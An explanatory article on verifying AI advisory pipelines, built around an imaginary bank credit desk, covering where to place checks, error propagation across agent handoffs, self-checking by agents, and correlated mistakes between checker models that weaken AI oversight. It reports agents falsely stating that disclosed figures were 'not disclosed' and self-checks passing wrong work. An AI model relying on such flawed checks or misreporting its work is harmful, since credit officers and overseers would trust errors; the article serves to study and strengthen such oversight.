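# Independent verification, context isolation and drift monitoring in AI advisory pipelines

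## How several AI components produce one piece of advice, and how it goes wrong

An advisory pipeline is a set of AI components whose outputs combine into one recommendation, which a person uses to make a decision. Each component is a single call to a model, or an agent built on a model, with its own instructions and inputs. Most of the models are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and generate text in response to text. Each component works from the output of earlier ones, so a plausible mistake near the start can reach the person making the decision without being flagged.

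Three practices address this problem. In independent verification, a model, program or person that did not produce an output checks it. Context isolation keeps the producer's conversation, reasoning or conclusions from the checker, which might otherwise repeat them. Drift monitoring tracks changes in how the pipeline behaves over time.

Bank lending already has pipelines of this kind. Before a bank lends to a company, its staff write a credit memo, which requests approval of a loan amount (DBS, *CEO Tan Shu Shan on how agentic AI is transforming the bank*). At DBS, Southeast Asia's largest bank by assets, a chain of roughly 70 to 80 agents assembles the memos for large corporate customers, according to Computer Weekly. finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* counts more than 70 tasks rather than agents, and describes the product as a first draft that relationship managers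 and credit risk managers refine. It reports that DBS hopes for a time saving of at least 30 percent, but gives no error rate. In a similar layered design outlined in McKinsey's *The future is agentic*, some agents read the filings, calculate ratios and write drafts, others check completeness, logic and compliance with policy, and others compile the result for a credit officer to validate.

### The credit desk

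In a smaller, imaginary pipeline, a bank desk produces 20 credit memos a week. Each memo contains 50 claims that someone could check against a document or a calculation, for a total of 1,000 claims a week. Five components work in sequence.

| Component | What it receives | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | The loan request and the bank's files on the borrower | A ranked selection of pages |
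| Extraction of financial figures | The selected pages | A table of figures with dates and units |
| Market analysis | The figures and reports on the borrower's industry | A page of prose on demand, prices and competitors |
| Risk assessment | The figures and the market page | A risk grade with reasons |
| Synthesis | The figures, the market page, the grade and its reasons | The finished memo |

A model's context is everything it receives as input when it produces an answer: its instructions, any documents, the outputs of earlier components, and the conversation so far. Its only other source of information is its training, which will not include this borrower's loan agreements. The synthesis component at the desk has never had the annual report in its context and instead has a table that another component extracted from some of the report's pages.

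A handoff is the point at which one component's output becomes another's input. That output is usually much shorter than what the sending component received, and published designs show this narrowing. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), on corporate credit underwriting, filters and ranks passages before extraction, then handles prose and tables by different methods. In *CreditXAI* (2025), a system for rating companies' credit, a chief analyst agent receives scores, ratings and supporting reasons from the analysts below it, and a separate agent writes the report from the chief analyst's output.

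This compression is useful because it keeps bulky data from crowding the agents' contexts. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe their own company's system of more than 50 agents, in which programs process the raw data remotely and only summaries reach the agents. But an assumption can be lost along with the data. In the paper's example of a simpler design, one agent assumes that the fiscal year ends in December and another assumes March. The parent agent then receives conflicting outputs, and nothing in its context explains the conflict.

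Little of this is unique to banks. *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (2025) cites multi-agent systems that justify the medical necessity of treatments, and another that models a Chinese law firm. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical management consulting firm whose panel of agents plans a product launch. One agent favours aggressive social-media campaigns, the others go along with it, and the final strategy leaves out trade shows and business partnerships.

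### Four ways the memo can go wrong

Suppose a packaging manufacturer wants to borrow $20 million for a new production line. It already owes $28 million, so the loan would bring its debt to $48 million. Last year it earned $12 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA, a common stand-in for the cash a business generates), down from $16 million the year before. Its debt after the loan would be 4.0 times last year's EBITDA.

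A wrong figure can pass through every component of the pipeline. The extraction component takes EBITDA from the wrong column of the annual report and passes on $16 million. Risk assessment divides 48 by 16, gets 3.0 and grades the loan as moderate risk. Synthesis then produces a paragraph about comfortable borrowing levels. Every calculation after the extraction is correct, so repeating the arithmetic would not reveal the error. Reid and colleagues give a similar example from a factory, where a forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", a purchasing agent orders material for 105,000 units, and two further agents rearrange production and book trucks. They argue that a human colleague might have questioned the number, whereas an LLM agent typically accepts it as a premise. Their example does not show how often this happens.

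The memo can also draw a wrong conclusion from correct figures. It correctly reports that the manufacturer's revenue rose by 9 percent, and concludes that demand for packaging is growing. According to the annual report, however, the company raised its prices to cover the cost of pulp, and the tonnage it sold fell by 4 percent. That drop is an argument against a loan for extra capacity, but checking the 9 percent against the accounts would not reveal the error. Handoffs between agents invite such errors because the receiving agent can interpret a word differently. In another invented case from Reid and colleagues, an agent that manages a power grid reports a substation as "stable", meaning out of immediate danger, and an agent that drafts public announcements writes that power is back.

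The memo also misses a covenant, which is a condition in a loan agreement that the borrower must keep. A breach usually gives the lender the right to demand repayment or new terms. The manufacturer's existing loan limits its debt to 3.5 times EBITDA, and the new loan would breach that limit as soon as the money arrives. The retrieval component ranked the relevant page too low to pass it on, so no later component had it in its context. This error is an omission, meaning that something relevant was left out, and it can occur even if all 50 claims in the memo are true. One error can also mask another. Even if retrieval had found the covenant, the mistaken ratio of 3.0 would have made the borrower appear to be within the limit.

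The wrong column, the mistaken cause and the missing covenant are all subtle errors: each leaves the text fluent and plausible.

The last kind of failure is drift, a change over time in how a component or pipeline behaves, whether or not anyone intended it. It need not involve a false statement in any memo. In January, the risk component grades borrowers with debt of about 4.0 times EBITDA as "elevated" risk. By September, it grades borrowers with much the same accounts as "moderate". The model's provider may have released a new version, a colleague may have reworded the instructions, or an upstream component may have started describing markets more optimistically. Reid and colleagues warn that a new model version can fundamentally change how a multi-agent system behaves, and they advise re-testing any agent after an update. The Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders*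 (2026) lists drift among the familiar problems of statistical scoring models and associates text-generating tools with invented content and doubtful sourcing. That division seems too neat when a text-generating component assigns the risk grade. Drift is not always a fault, since the September grades might be better, but it is a problem that nobody at the desk decided to change them.

### Why the finished text hides the failure

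The best available measurement of how often such memos contain errors comes from investment research. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos on 30 companies over 12 quarters, using only official company documents. They split the memos into 77,272 claims and used a program to check each claim against the same documents. The documents contradicted 1.17 to 1.77 percent of the claims, depending on the agent, but 37 to 41 percent of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

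Those numbers differ mostly because each memo contains many claims, any of which could be wrong. If each of *n* claims is independently wrong with probability *p*, the chance that a memo contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 50 claims and an error rate of 1.5 percent, that chance is 53 percent. In practice, errors cluster in the same memos, which lowers the figure. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the formula gives about 68 percent, but Luo and colleagues found errors in only 37 percent of memos, because those with any contradicted claims had three on average.

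At the same rates, seven or eight of the credit desk's 20 weekly memos would contain a contradicted claim. This estimate is rough, since the study tested single agents writing for investors. It may also be too low, because Luo and colleagues do not count a claim as an error when their program could find no evidence either way, which happened for 5 to 11 percent of claims. Human reviewers confirmed 94 percent of a sample of 200 contradictions, but the results for the audit of claims that the program had passed are blank in the preprint.

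A reader cannot tell from the text which memos are affected, because the synthesis component writes every sentence in the same tone, whether it rests on an audited table or on a guess made two handoffs earlier. A human analyst who had only skimmed the loan agreement might write more cautiously about it, and an experienced credit officer would notice. The Legal 500 describes machine-written text as "accurate but uninflected, comprehensive but unweighted". Confident wording adds to the difficulty, and Reid and colleagues describe an "illusion of competence".

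Consistency within a memo can also mislead, because parts that draw on the same extracted figure will agree whether the figure is right or wrong. An error can even come with a plausible explanation. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, tested AI reviewers on 300 synthetic credit memos with known defects. One memo lists an applicant's monthly income as NT$37,000 but uses NT$31,700 in the affordability test, excluding NT$5,300 of overtime as non-recurring. The subtraction is correct and the reason sounds prudent, but the deduction conflicts with the memo's own account of the applicant's income.

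An omission is usually invisible in the text, but occasionally it appears as a false statement. Codex wrote 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure that was in the documents. In a memo on the retailer Home Depot, it reported comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release gave an increase of 0.8 percent. A checker can refute such a statement. There was no such statement about the desk's missing covenant, so a method that starts by extracting claims from the finished memo, as Luo and colleagues' does, cannot count it. Liu also left omissions out of his test, so neither study shows how common they are.

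Each September memo is internally consistent, so drift would show only in a comparison with the January memos. A credit officer reviewing a single memo has no reason to make that comparison.

### Catching an error and noticing a decline

The desk therefore has two separate tasks. The first is to catch an error in a particular memo before someone lends money on it, which requires the memo, its sources and a checker. The second is to notice if the memos are getting worse overall, which requires records from many weeks and some way of comparing similar memos.

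The basic measures of how well a checker catches errors are recall and precision. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that point to real errors. Suppose 16 of the week's 1,000 claims are wrong, and a checker raises 20 alarms, 12 of which point to real errors. Its recall is 12 of 16, or 75 percent, and its precision is 12 of 20, or 60 percent. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide because a checker that never raised an alarm would classify 98.4 percent of the claims correctly but find no errors.

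F1 combines the two measures into one score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This checker's F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or about 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a checker scores badly if either is very low. A checker that flagged all 1,000 claims would have 100 percent recall but 1.6 percent precision. Its F1 would be 0.03, while an ordinary average would be 0.51.

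Recall, precision and F1 all need careful reading. Recall depends on a full count of the real errors, and if the desk counts only errors among the 50 claims, it does not count a missing covenant. Precision depends on how common errors are. Liu's memos had a defect in 37 percent of the items under review, which he notes is far more than in practice. If 37 percent of the desk's claims were wrong, the same checker, with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms on sound claims, would have a precision of about 98 percent instead of 60. Liu therefore reports false alarms as a share of defect-free items, which does not depend on how common errors are. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, although a false alarm may take an analyst five minutes to clear and a missed covenant may cost the bank a good part of the loan.

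A checker's good score on single memos does not show that it can detect drift over time. Suppose that over six months the number of wrong claims rises from 16 to 24 a week, or from 0.8 to 1.2 per memo, which a reader would hardly notice. Over the same months the checker's recall falls from 75 to 50 percent, perhaps because it is bad at catching the new kinds of error. It still catches 12 errors a week, so the desk's log of caught errors stays flat, while the number that reach the credit officer rises from 4 to 12 a week.

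## Where to place checks and what to check against

A pipeline can check the finished memo all at once, or check one component's work at a handoff, before the next component builds on it. The better choice depends on how much harder errors are to find and fix once they reach the memo.

Suppose each of the credit desk's five components introduces a material error, one large enough to change the risk grade or the lending decision, in 3 percent of memos. The probability that a memo has no material error is then 0.97⁵, or 85.9 percent. The other 14.1 percent of memos, nearly three of the week's 20, are flawed.

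If a check after each component removes 80 percent of that component's errors, the error rate per component falls to 0.03 × 0.2, or 0.6 percent. The share of flawed memos falls to 1 − 0.994⁵, or 3.0 percent. But catching an error doesn't guarantee a proper repair. If a third of the caught errors are not properly repaired, the error rate per component is 0.03 × (0.2 + 0.8/3), or 1.4 percent, and 6.8 percent of memos are flawed.

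| Arrangement | Errors left per component | Flawed memos |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.0% | 14.1% |
| Check after each component, removing 80% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| The same, with a third of caught errors badly repaired | 1.4% | 6.8% |
| One check at the end, removing 80% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| One check at the end, removing 50% | 1.5% | 7.3% |

A single check at the end works as well as five checks along the way if it removes the same share of errors. The case for checking at handoffs therefore depends on errors becoming harder to find or repair as they move down the chain.

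These figures are based on the assumptions that the components err independently and equally often, that a check finds every kind of error equally well, and that it never makes a correct statement wrong. In practice, a borrower's messy accounts may cause errors in several components at once, and a check that finds 80 percent of wrong figures may find no missing covenants. The calculation also includes only one chance of catching each error. If every check re-examined all the earlier work, and missed errors independently of the other checks, fewer than 1 percent of memos would be flawed.

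### An experiment with checks at every handoff

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested the effect of where checks are placed in a chain of four agents. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst agent calculates changes and ratios, a writer agent writes up the results in 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer agent checks that the text is consistent. Only the researcher sees the filings. Singh and Pawar used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a test set with known numerical answers, and altered 346 figures immediately after the researcher extracted them. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 percent, and percentages by 3 to 12 points, then let the other agents continue.

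The altered figures became harder to detect as they moved through the pipeline. OpenAI's GPT-4o, working without the filings, flagged 72.0 percent of them in the researcher's output but 50.9 percent in the final report. The rate for a program that compared numbers with the correct values fell from 91.9 to 67.1 percent. Both rates fell most at the first handoff, where a cost figure becomes a growth rate that a checker can test only by redoing the calculation. Part of the decline may be harmless, because agents drop figures as they condense the text, and no checker can flag a figure that is no longer there.

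Singh and Pawar then ran a pipeline three ways. With no checks, 60.7 percent of the altered figures survived into the final report. With one check after the last agent, 58.4 percent survived. When the same program checked every handoff and passed on its corrections, 16.2 percent survived. With these checks, 68.6 percent of reports were free of altered figures, compared with 20.0 percent with the end check. Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than method, and they describe placement as the only difference between the arrangements.

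That description is wrong, because the end check could not send a report back and so could not have lowered the survival rate however many errors it found. The gap between 60.7 and 58.4 percent, eight figures out of 346, looks like ordinary variation between two runs. The experiment compares checks that can lead to corrections with one that only records errors. A fairer end check would return the report for repair. In the earlier measurement, on a pipeline with a different model, the matching program recognised 67.1 percent of the altered figures in the final report. If the agents had corrected all of those, at most a third of the errors would have survived, and possibly far fewer, because some of the unrecognised figures had probably dropped out of the text. Early checks may still be better, but their advantage is likely to be much smaller than 42 percentage points.

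At the individual handoffs, the check after the researcher caught 75.4 percent of the altered figures, the one after the analyst 51.7 percent, and the one after the writer 10.7 percent. Singh and Pawar advise against paying for that last check when money is short. But they planted every error at the start of the chain, so the last check had no new errors to find, whereas the desk's later components make their own mistakes. The 10.7 percent is also a share of all 346 errors, and only 24.6 percent of the altered figures were still in the writer's text. The check caught roughly four in ten of those.

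Later checks of the same kind mostly caught altered figures that the first check had already caught, so 23.1 percent of the errors escaped all three checks. If the checks had been independent, only 10.6 percent (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) would have escaped. Repeating the check was still useful because many corrections did not work the first time, and 70.2 percent of the altered figures were still in the analyst's text after the first check.

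Repair was the weak point throughout. Of the 266 altered figures that the checks caught, 87 (32.7 percent) were removed but not replaced with the correct value. The program told the next agent which value to use, but the agent left a gap instead. A gap is less dangerous than a false figure because a credit officer can see it, but a memo without a debt ratio still needs more work. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next agent's context. At the desk, that would mean correcting the extraction table and rerunning every component that used it.

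The catch rates are also higher than a bank should expect. Singh and Pawar's program already had the correct values, which a bank would first have to find in the borrower's documents. They tested only numbers, and only alterations of 5 percent or more. They acknowledge that smaller alterations may be more common in some fields and harder to catch.

### What the error-amplification factors measure

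*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and that a central coordinator limits the amplification to 4.4 times. These widely quoted figures seem to be more dramatic evidence for checking between agents, and are easily read as meaning that an unchecked group of agents gets 17 times as many answers wrong as a single agent.

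The study's success rates rule this out. Single agents failed 53.4 percent of the tasks, so a system that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often. Independent agents failed 63.0 percent, or 1.18 times as often as single agents, and agents under a coordinator failed 53.7 percent, almost the same as single agents.

In the current version of the paper, Kim and colleagues call 17.2 and 4.4 "trace-level" factors. They derived these factors from the text the agents produced while working, not from the final answers, and assigned one constant to each arrangement across all six sets of tasks. An earlier version defined error amplification as a ratio of failure probabilities, which probably explains the misreading. In their statistical model predicting success, the factor had no significant effect once they accounted for other features of coordination (p = 0.658).

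The factor of 17.2 also comes from a different structure than the credit desk's. Kim and colleagues' independent agents work in parallel without communicating, and a final step combines their outputs. None builds on another's work, so the factor does not measure how errors grow across handoffs.

The study's more useful result is that cross-checking by a coordinator or fellow agents reduced factual errors by 22.7 percent on average, and by 31.4 percent on financial analysis, when the researchers held tools, prompts and computing budgets equal. If the desk's checks removed 31.4 percent of errors instead of 80 percent, the share of flawed memos would fall only from 14.1 to 9.9 percent.

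A coordinator raised the success rate on the financial tasks from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, although part of that gain may come from dividing up the work. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every multi-agent arrangement did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. The coordinator also cut "context omission" to 8.3 percent, from between 15.8 and 25.2 percent for single agents. Context omission means failing to use something established earlier in the task, so it would not include a covenant on a page that no agent retrieved.

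### What a check can rest on

Kim and colleagues attribute the larger reduction in finance to structured numerical outputs, which are easier to verify. A checker needs a standard, and the source of that standard limits what the checker can establish.

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) ranks checks from L0 to L5 by what they rely on. An L0 check relies on a model's judgment. A second model's answer counts as L0 because it comes from the same kind of error-prone process as the answer under review. L1 checks apply fixed rules taken from the problem itself, and L2 checks compare the answer with an independent standard, such as a measured value or a known correct answer. L3 and L4 checks use formal systems that can also prove, within a defined area, that nothing is missing. L5 would extend that proof to everything, which Yin argues is impossible.

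The scale is a useful way to question a check, but it is one author's proposal and has had little testing. When language models classified checks using Yin's instructions, their agreement with Yin was only moderate (a kappa of 0.43 to 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and no independent human raters have tried it. A high level on the scale also doesn't guarantee good results. Yin built a mathematics system around a verifier that had passed all 42 of its own tests. In three runs, the system solved 13 to 16 of 20 problems, while the same model without the system solved all 20 each time. The model had split the problems up badly and given the verifier the wrong things to check. For the same reason, the extraction component at the desk should not decide which figures its checker examines.

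Four kinds of check are open to the desk. They are ranked here by how little their verdicts depend on a model's judgement.

Ordinary code can repeat every calculation in the memo with little compute and get the same result each time. If the risk component divided 48 by 16 and wrote 2.8, the code would catch the error, but it would accept the mistaken 3.0 because the division is correct. Code can expose the wrong figure only if it can calculate it another way, such as by adding operating profit to depreciation and amortisation. Even that fails if the extraction component took all of those numbers from the same wrong column.

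Comparing the memo with the source document tests the inputs themselves. Yin rates a match with an independently known correct value above recalculation, which is the better order for establishing that a memo is true. The comparison has to cover the line item, year and unit as well as the number. The $16 million appears in the manufacturer's annual report as the previous year's EBITDA, so a program that searched only for the number would pass it. A checker that also looks for support for the memo's explanations can catch the mistaken claim about demand, because the report shows that prices rose and tonnage fell. That takes interpretation, so the result is less certain than a match between two numbers. Neither kind of comparison would catch the missing covenant, because the memo never mentions it.

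Written rules can catch omissions that someone has foreseen, but no list of rules will cover every omission. The bank's policy might require every memo to list the covenants in the borrower's existing loans, with a page reference and the ratio after the new loan. Code can then flag an empty entry. The page reference matters because a component that never received the loan agreement might write "none". A rule can also require memos to separate price from volume whenever they discuss growth, which would expose the mistaken claim about demand. But rules do not correct the figures they are applied to, so the wrong EBITDA would still hide the breach.

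Yin tried a simple rule of this kind on 20 fictional patients, flagging diagnoses when the necessary facts had not been recorded. After some adjustment, it caught all three overconfident diagnoses without a false alarm. The sample was tiny, but the rule took few resources and caught one diagnosis that a human reviewer had accepted.

Many rules require interpretation, such as whether a memo has considered a downturn adequately, and a model may have to apply them. GLEAN, the method in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026), does this for medical diagnosis. An agent orders examinations and reaches a diagnosis, and GLEAN retrieves clinical guidelines relevant to that diagnosis. For each step of the agent's work, a judge model assesses whether the step follows a guideline, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes the rating *s*. GLEAN converts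 the ratings into log-odds and adds them up, halving the weight for each step further back:

S = Σ 0.5^(T − i) × log(sᵢ / (1 − sᵢ))

Here *T* is the number of steps and *i* runs from 1 to *T*. When there are several guidelines, GLEAN does this for both the average and the lowest rating at each step. A regression fitted to 100 cases with known answers then converts the totals into a probability that the diagnosis is right. In uncertain cases, GLEAN can consult another guideline and mark down steps that fit a rival diagnosis equally well.

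The researchers tested GLEAN on hospital records covering three abdominal diseases, with 2,000 attempted diagnoses from each of two models, half of them correct. They measured how often a correct diagnosis scored higher than an incorrect one (the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing). With the larger model, a judge without guidelines had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82, depending on the disease, and GLEAN with three guidelines had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.98.

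The guidelines explain only part of the difference, because GLEAN also rates every step and learns from the 100 known cases. A cleaner comparison is to ask a model how likely the diagnosis was to be correct, with and without a guideline. Adding the guideline raised the score modestly, from 0.79 to 0.86, from 0.74 to 0.79 and from 0.75 to 0.86. Of the half of pancreatitis diagnoses that GLEAN rated most likely to be right, 28 percent were wrong, even with the full method and its extra checks on uncertain cases. A bank would also struggle to assemble a similar set of known cases, because it can take years to find out whether a loan's grade was right.

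A model's opinion is the weakest basis for a check when the model has no source or rule to check against, because it can judge only whether something is plausible. Singh and Pawar gave the altered figures to four other models before the later agents had processed them. The best, Qwen3.5, flagged 87.0 percent of them, and the weakest, a version of Llama 3, flagged 51.4 percent. All four caught altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts, since a large company's costs could easily be 13 percent higher. Singh and Pawar give no false-alarm rate, so we don't know how many correct figures the models also flagged.

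Newer models may well be better at noticing oddities, but EBITDA of $16 million wouldn't look odd for a company that earned exactly that a year earlier. A second model may also share the first one's mistakes. But it might catch a wider range of problems, including ones nobody had written a rule for, such as a memo that treats higher revenue as higher demand, or one on an indebted company that doesn't mention covenants.

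| What the check rests on | EBITDA from the wrong column | Mistaken claim about demand | Missing covenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculation by code | Missed, unless other figures give a second route | Missed | Missed |
| Source document | Caught if line and year must match | Caught if the checker tests explanations | Missed |
| Written rules | Missed | Caught if a rule separates price from volume | Caught if a rule requires every covenant |
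| Another model's opinion | Probably missed | Possibly caught | Possibly caught |

Each kind of check suits a different handoff. After retrieval, a rule can require the selected pages to include the borrower's loan agreements. This is the earliest point at which the desk could notice the missing covenant. The extraction table should be compared with the annual report while each figure still has its date and unit. After risk assessment, code can recalculate the ratios, and a model or an analyst can compare the market page's explanations with the source documents. The synthesis component can still miscopy a checked figure or overstate a conclusion, so the finished memo needs to be checked against the verified table and the bank's rules. That last check must be able to send the memo back to the component that made the error.

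## Choosing a second model as checker

Code and written rules do not cover every check. The bank needs a model to judge, for example, whether the annual report supports the memo's explanation of higher revenue. The easiest choice is the model that wrote the memo, because the desk already runs and pays for it.

### How well a producer checks itself

Detailed evidence on self-checking comes from terminal agents, which carry out computing tasks by typing commands. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran ten of these agents three times on each of 89 tasks. (These are not the Luo and colleagues who studied investment memos.) Language models read the record of each run and marked where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then rebuilt the agent's work up to that point and ran the official tests on it to find out whether the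 solution was already correct when the agent started checking it.

The agents checked their solutions in 99.5 percent of runs, although nobody had told them to. When a check flagged an error, the solution was wrong 92.7 percent of the time. But the checks flagged only 61.4 percent of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only about half of those. Of the solutions that passed the agents' own checks, 51.5 percent were correct.

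That last figure partly reflects how hard the tasks were. Only 31.9 percent of first solutions were correct, so a clean check raised the chance that a solution was correct by about 20 percentage points. A clean check would be more reassuring at the credit desk, where only 14.1 percent of memos in the earlier example had a material error. If self-checks worked as well there, about 6.5 percent of the memos that passed would still have a material error.

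Even this is probably optimistic, because a terminal agent can run a program and see it fail, while a model that rereads its own memo has no such test. Luo, Wei and colleagues also counted an error as exposed if the output of a check contradicted the task, even when the agent didn't notice at first. Their labels are imperfect too. On a sample of 20 runs, the three labelling models matched the human-reviewed labels 77 to 87 percent of the time.

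The four agents with the best final scores exposed the smallest shares of their own errors. GPT-5.5's first solution was right in 49.2 percent of cases, and its checks exposed 49.6 percent of the wrong ones. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, got only 12.0 percent of cases right at first but exposed 69.8 percent of its errors. GPT-5.5 isn't necessarily the worse checker, because a weak model probably makes many blatant errors that almost any test would reveal, while a strong model's remaining errors are harder to notice. A bank that upgrades its memo-writing model should therefore expect fewer errors, but its checker will probably miss a larger share of them.

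### When two checkers miss the same error

A second checker is useful only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose one checker misses a share *m₁* of errors and another misses a share *m₂*. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the answer if the misses are unrelated. The ρ in the second term is the correlation between the checkers' misses. It is 0 if a miss by one checker makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors.

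The formula comes from rearranging the definition of correlation. Each error scores 1 if a checker misses it and 0 if the checker finds it. A checker's average score is then *m*, and the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)). The correlation between two checkers is their joint miss rate minus *m₁m₂*, divided by the product of their standard deviations.

If the desk has two checkers that each miss 30 percent of errors, one checker alone would miss an average of 4.8 of the week's 16 wrong claims.

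| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Errors both checkers miss | Wrong claims missed per week | Extra claims the second checker catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 30.0% | 4.8 | 0 |

When two checkers have equal miss rates, a correlation of ρ between their misses reduces the number of extra errors the second one catches by a fraction ρ, relative to an independent checker. At a correlation of 0.5, for example, the second checker catches half as many extra errors as an independent one would.

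Correlation between two checkers' misses raises their joint miss rate by a larger factor when misses are rare. If each checker missed 1 percent of errors independently, both would miss one error in 10,000. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, both would miss about one in 200.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority's output. This should be very reliable if the teams' mistakes are unrelated.

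In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

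Six of the 27 versions never failed, and even the worst was right in 99.0 percent of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 if the failures were unrelated. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

One pair of programs shows how little a second version can add. A program from Virginia failed in 323 cases, and a program from Irvine failed in all of those and 613 others. If their failures had been unrelated, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same case. The correlation between their failures was about 0.59.

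The students had misunderstood the same things. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two possibilities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results at the program's limited precision. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

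Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the students had little work experience, though the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson concluded only that extra versions may add less reliability than the independence assumption predicts, not that they are useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which revisits the method for AI-written programs, reports that later work by Hatton found useful gains even without independence.

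Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programmers who never communicate can still fail together. Imagine all the programmers who might write a program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose version would fail on input *x*. A hard input has a high θ. If a manager picks two programmers at random, the chance that both versions fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that occur in use, this gives

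P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The product rule for independent failures leaves out the variance in difficulty across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the rule underestimates how often both models fail on the same input.

Checkers can likewise miss the same errors because those errors are hard for any model. Suppose 75 percent of the desk's errors are easy, and any model misses 10 percent of them. The other 25 percent are hard, and any model misses 90 percent of those. Each model then misses 30 percent of all errors, but two models both miss 21 percent, not the 9 percent expected if their misses were independent. Their misses have a correlation of 0.57, although neither model has influenced the other. A third model of the same kind would lower the share missed by all to only 18 percent, because most of the errors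 it found would be easy ones that the first two had already caught.

Which errors are hard to catch depends on how the checker works. The wrong EBITDA figure is hard to spot for a model that reads only the memo, but easy for a program that compares it with the annual report. When two checkers work differently, the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between how hard an error is for one checker and how hard it is for the other. That covariance can be zero, or even negative if each checker is good at catching errors that are hard for the other. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* also describes the work of Littlewood and Miller, who argued on similar lines that teams should use different development methods.

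### How similar language models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models from different companies are different enough to avoid this problem. It covered more than 350 models, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

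When two models both answered a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. After adjustment for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared underlying architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

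Two companies may sell the same model under different names. On Helm, a Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

These agreement rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not the ρ in the joint-miss formula. They matter when a checker works out its own answer and compares it with the memo. A checker that arrives at the same wrong figure will approve the mistake, whereas a different wrong figure would at least reveal a problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong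 whenever its own answer was wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same problem with a different measure of similarity. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, with unrelated errors, would both be right on 81 percent of questions. High agreement between accurate models is therefore no sign of shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues' measure, called CAPA, subtracts this chance agreement:

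CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and a higher score means they make more of the same mistakes.

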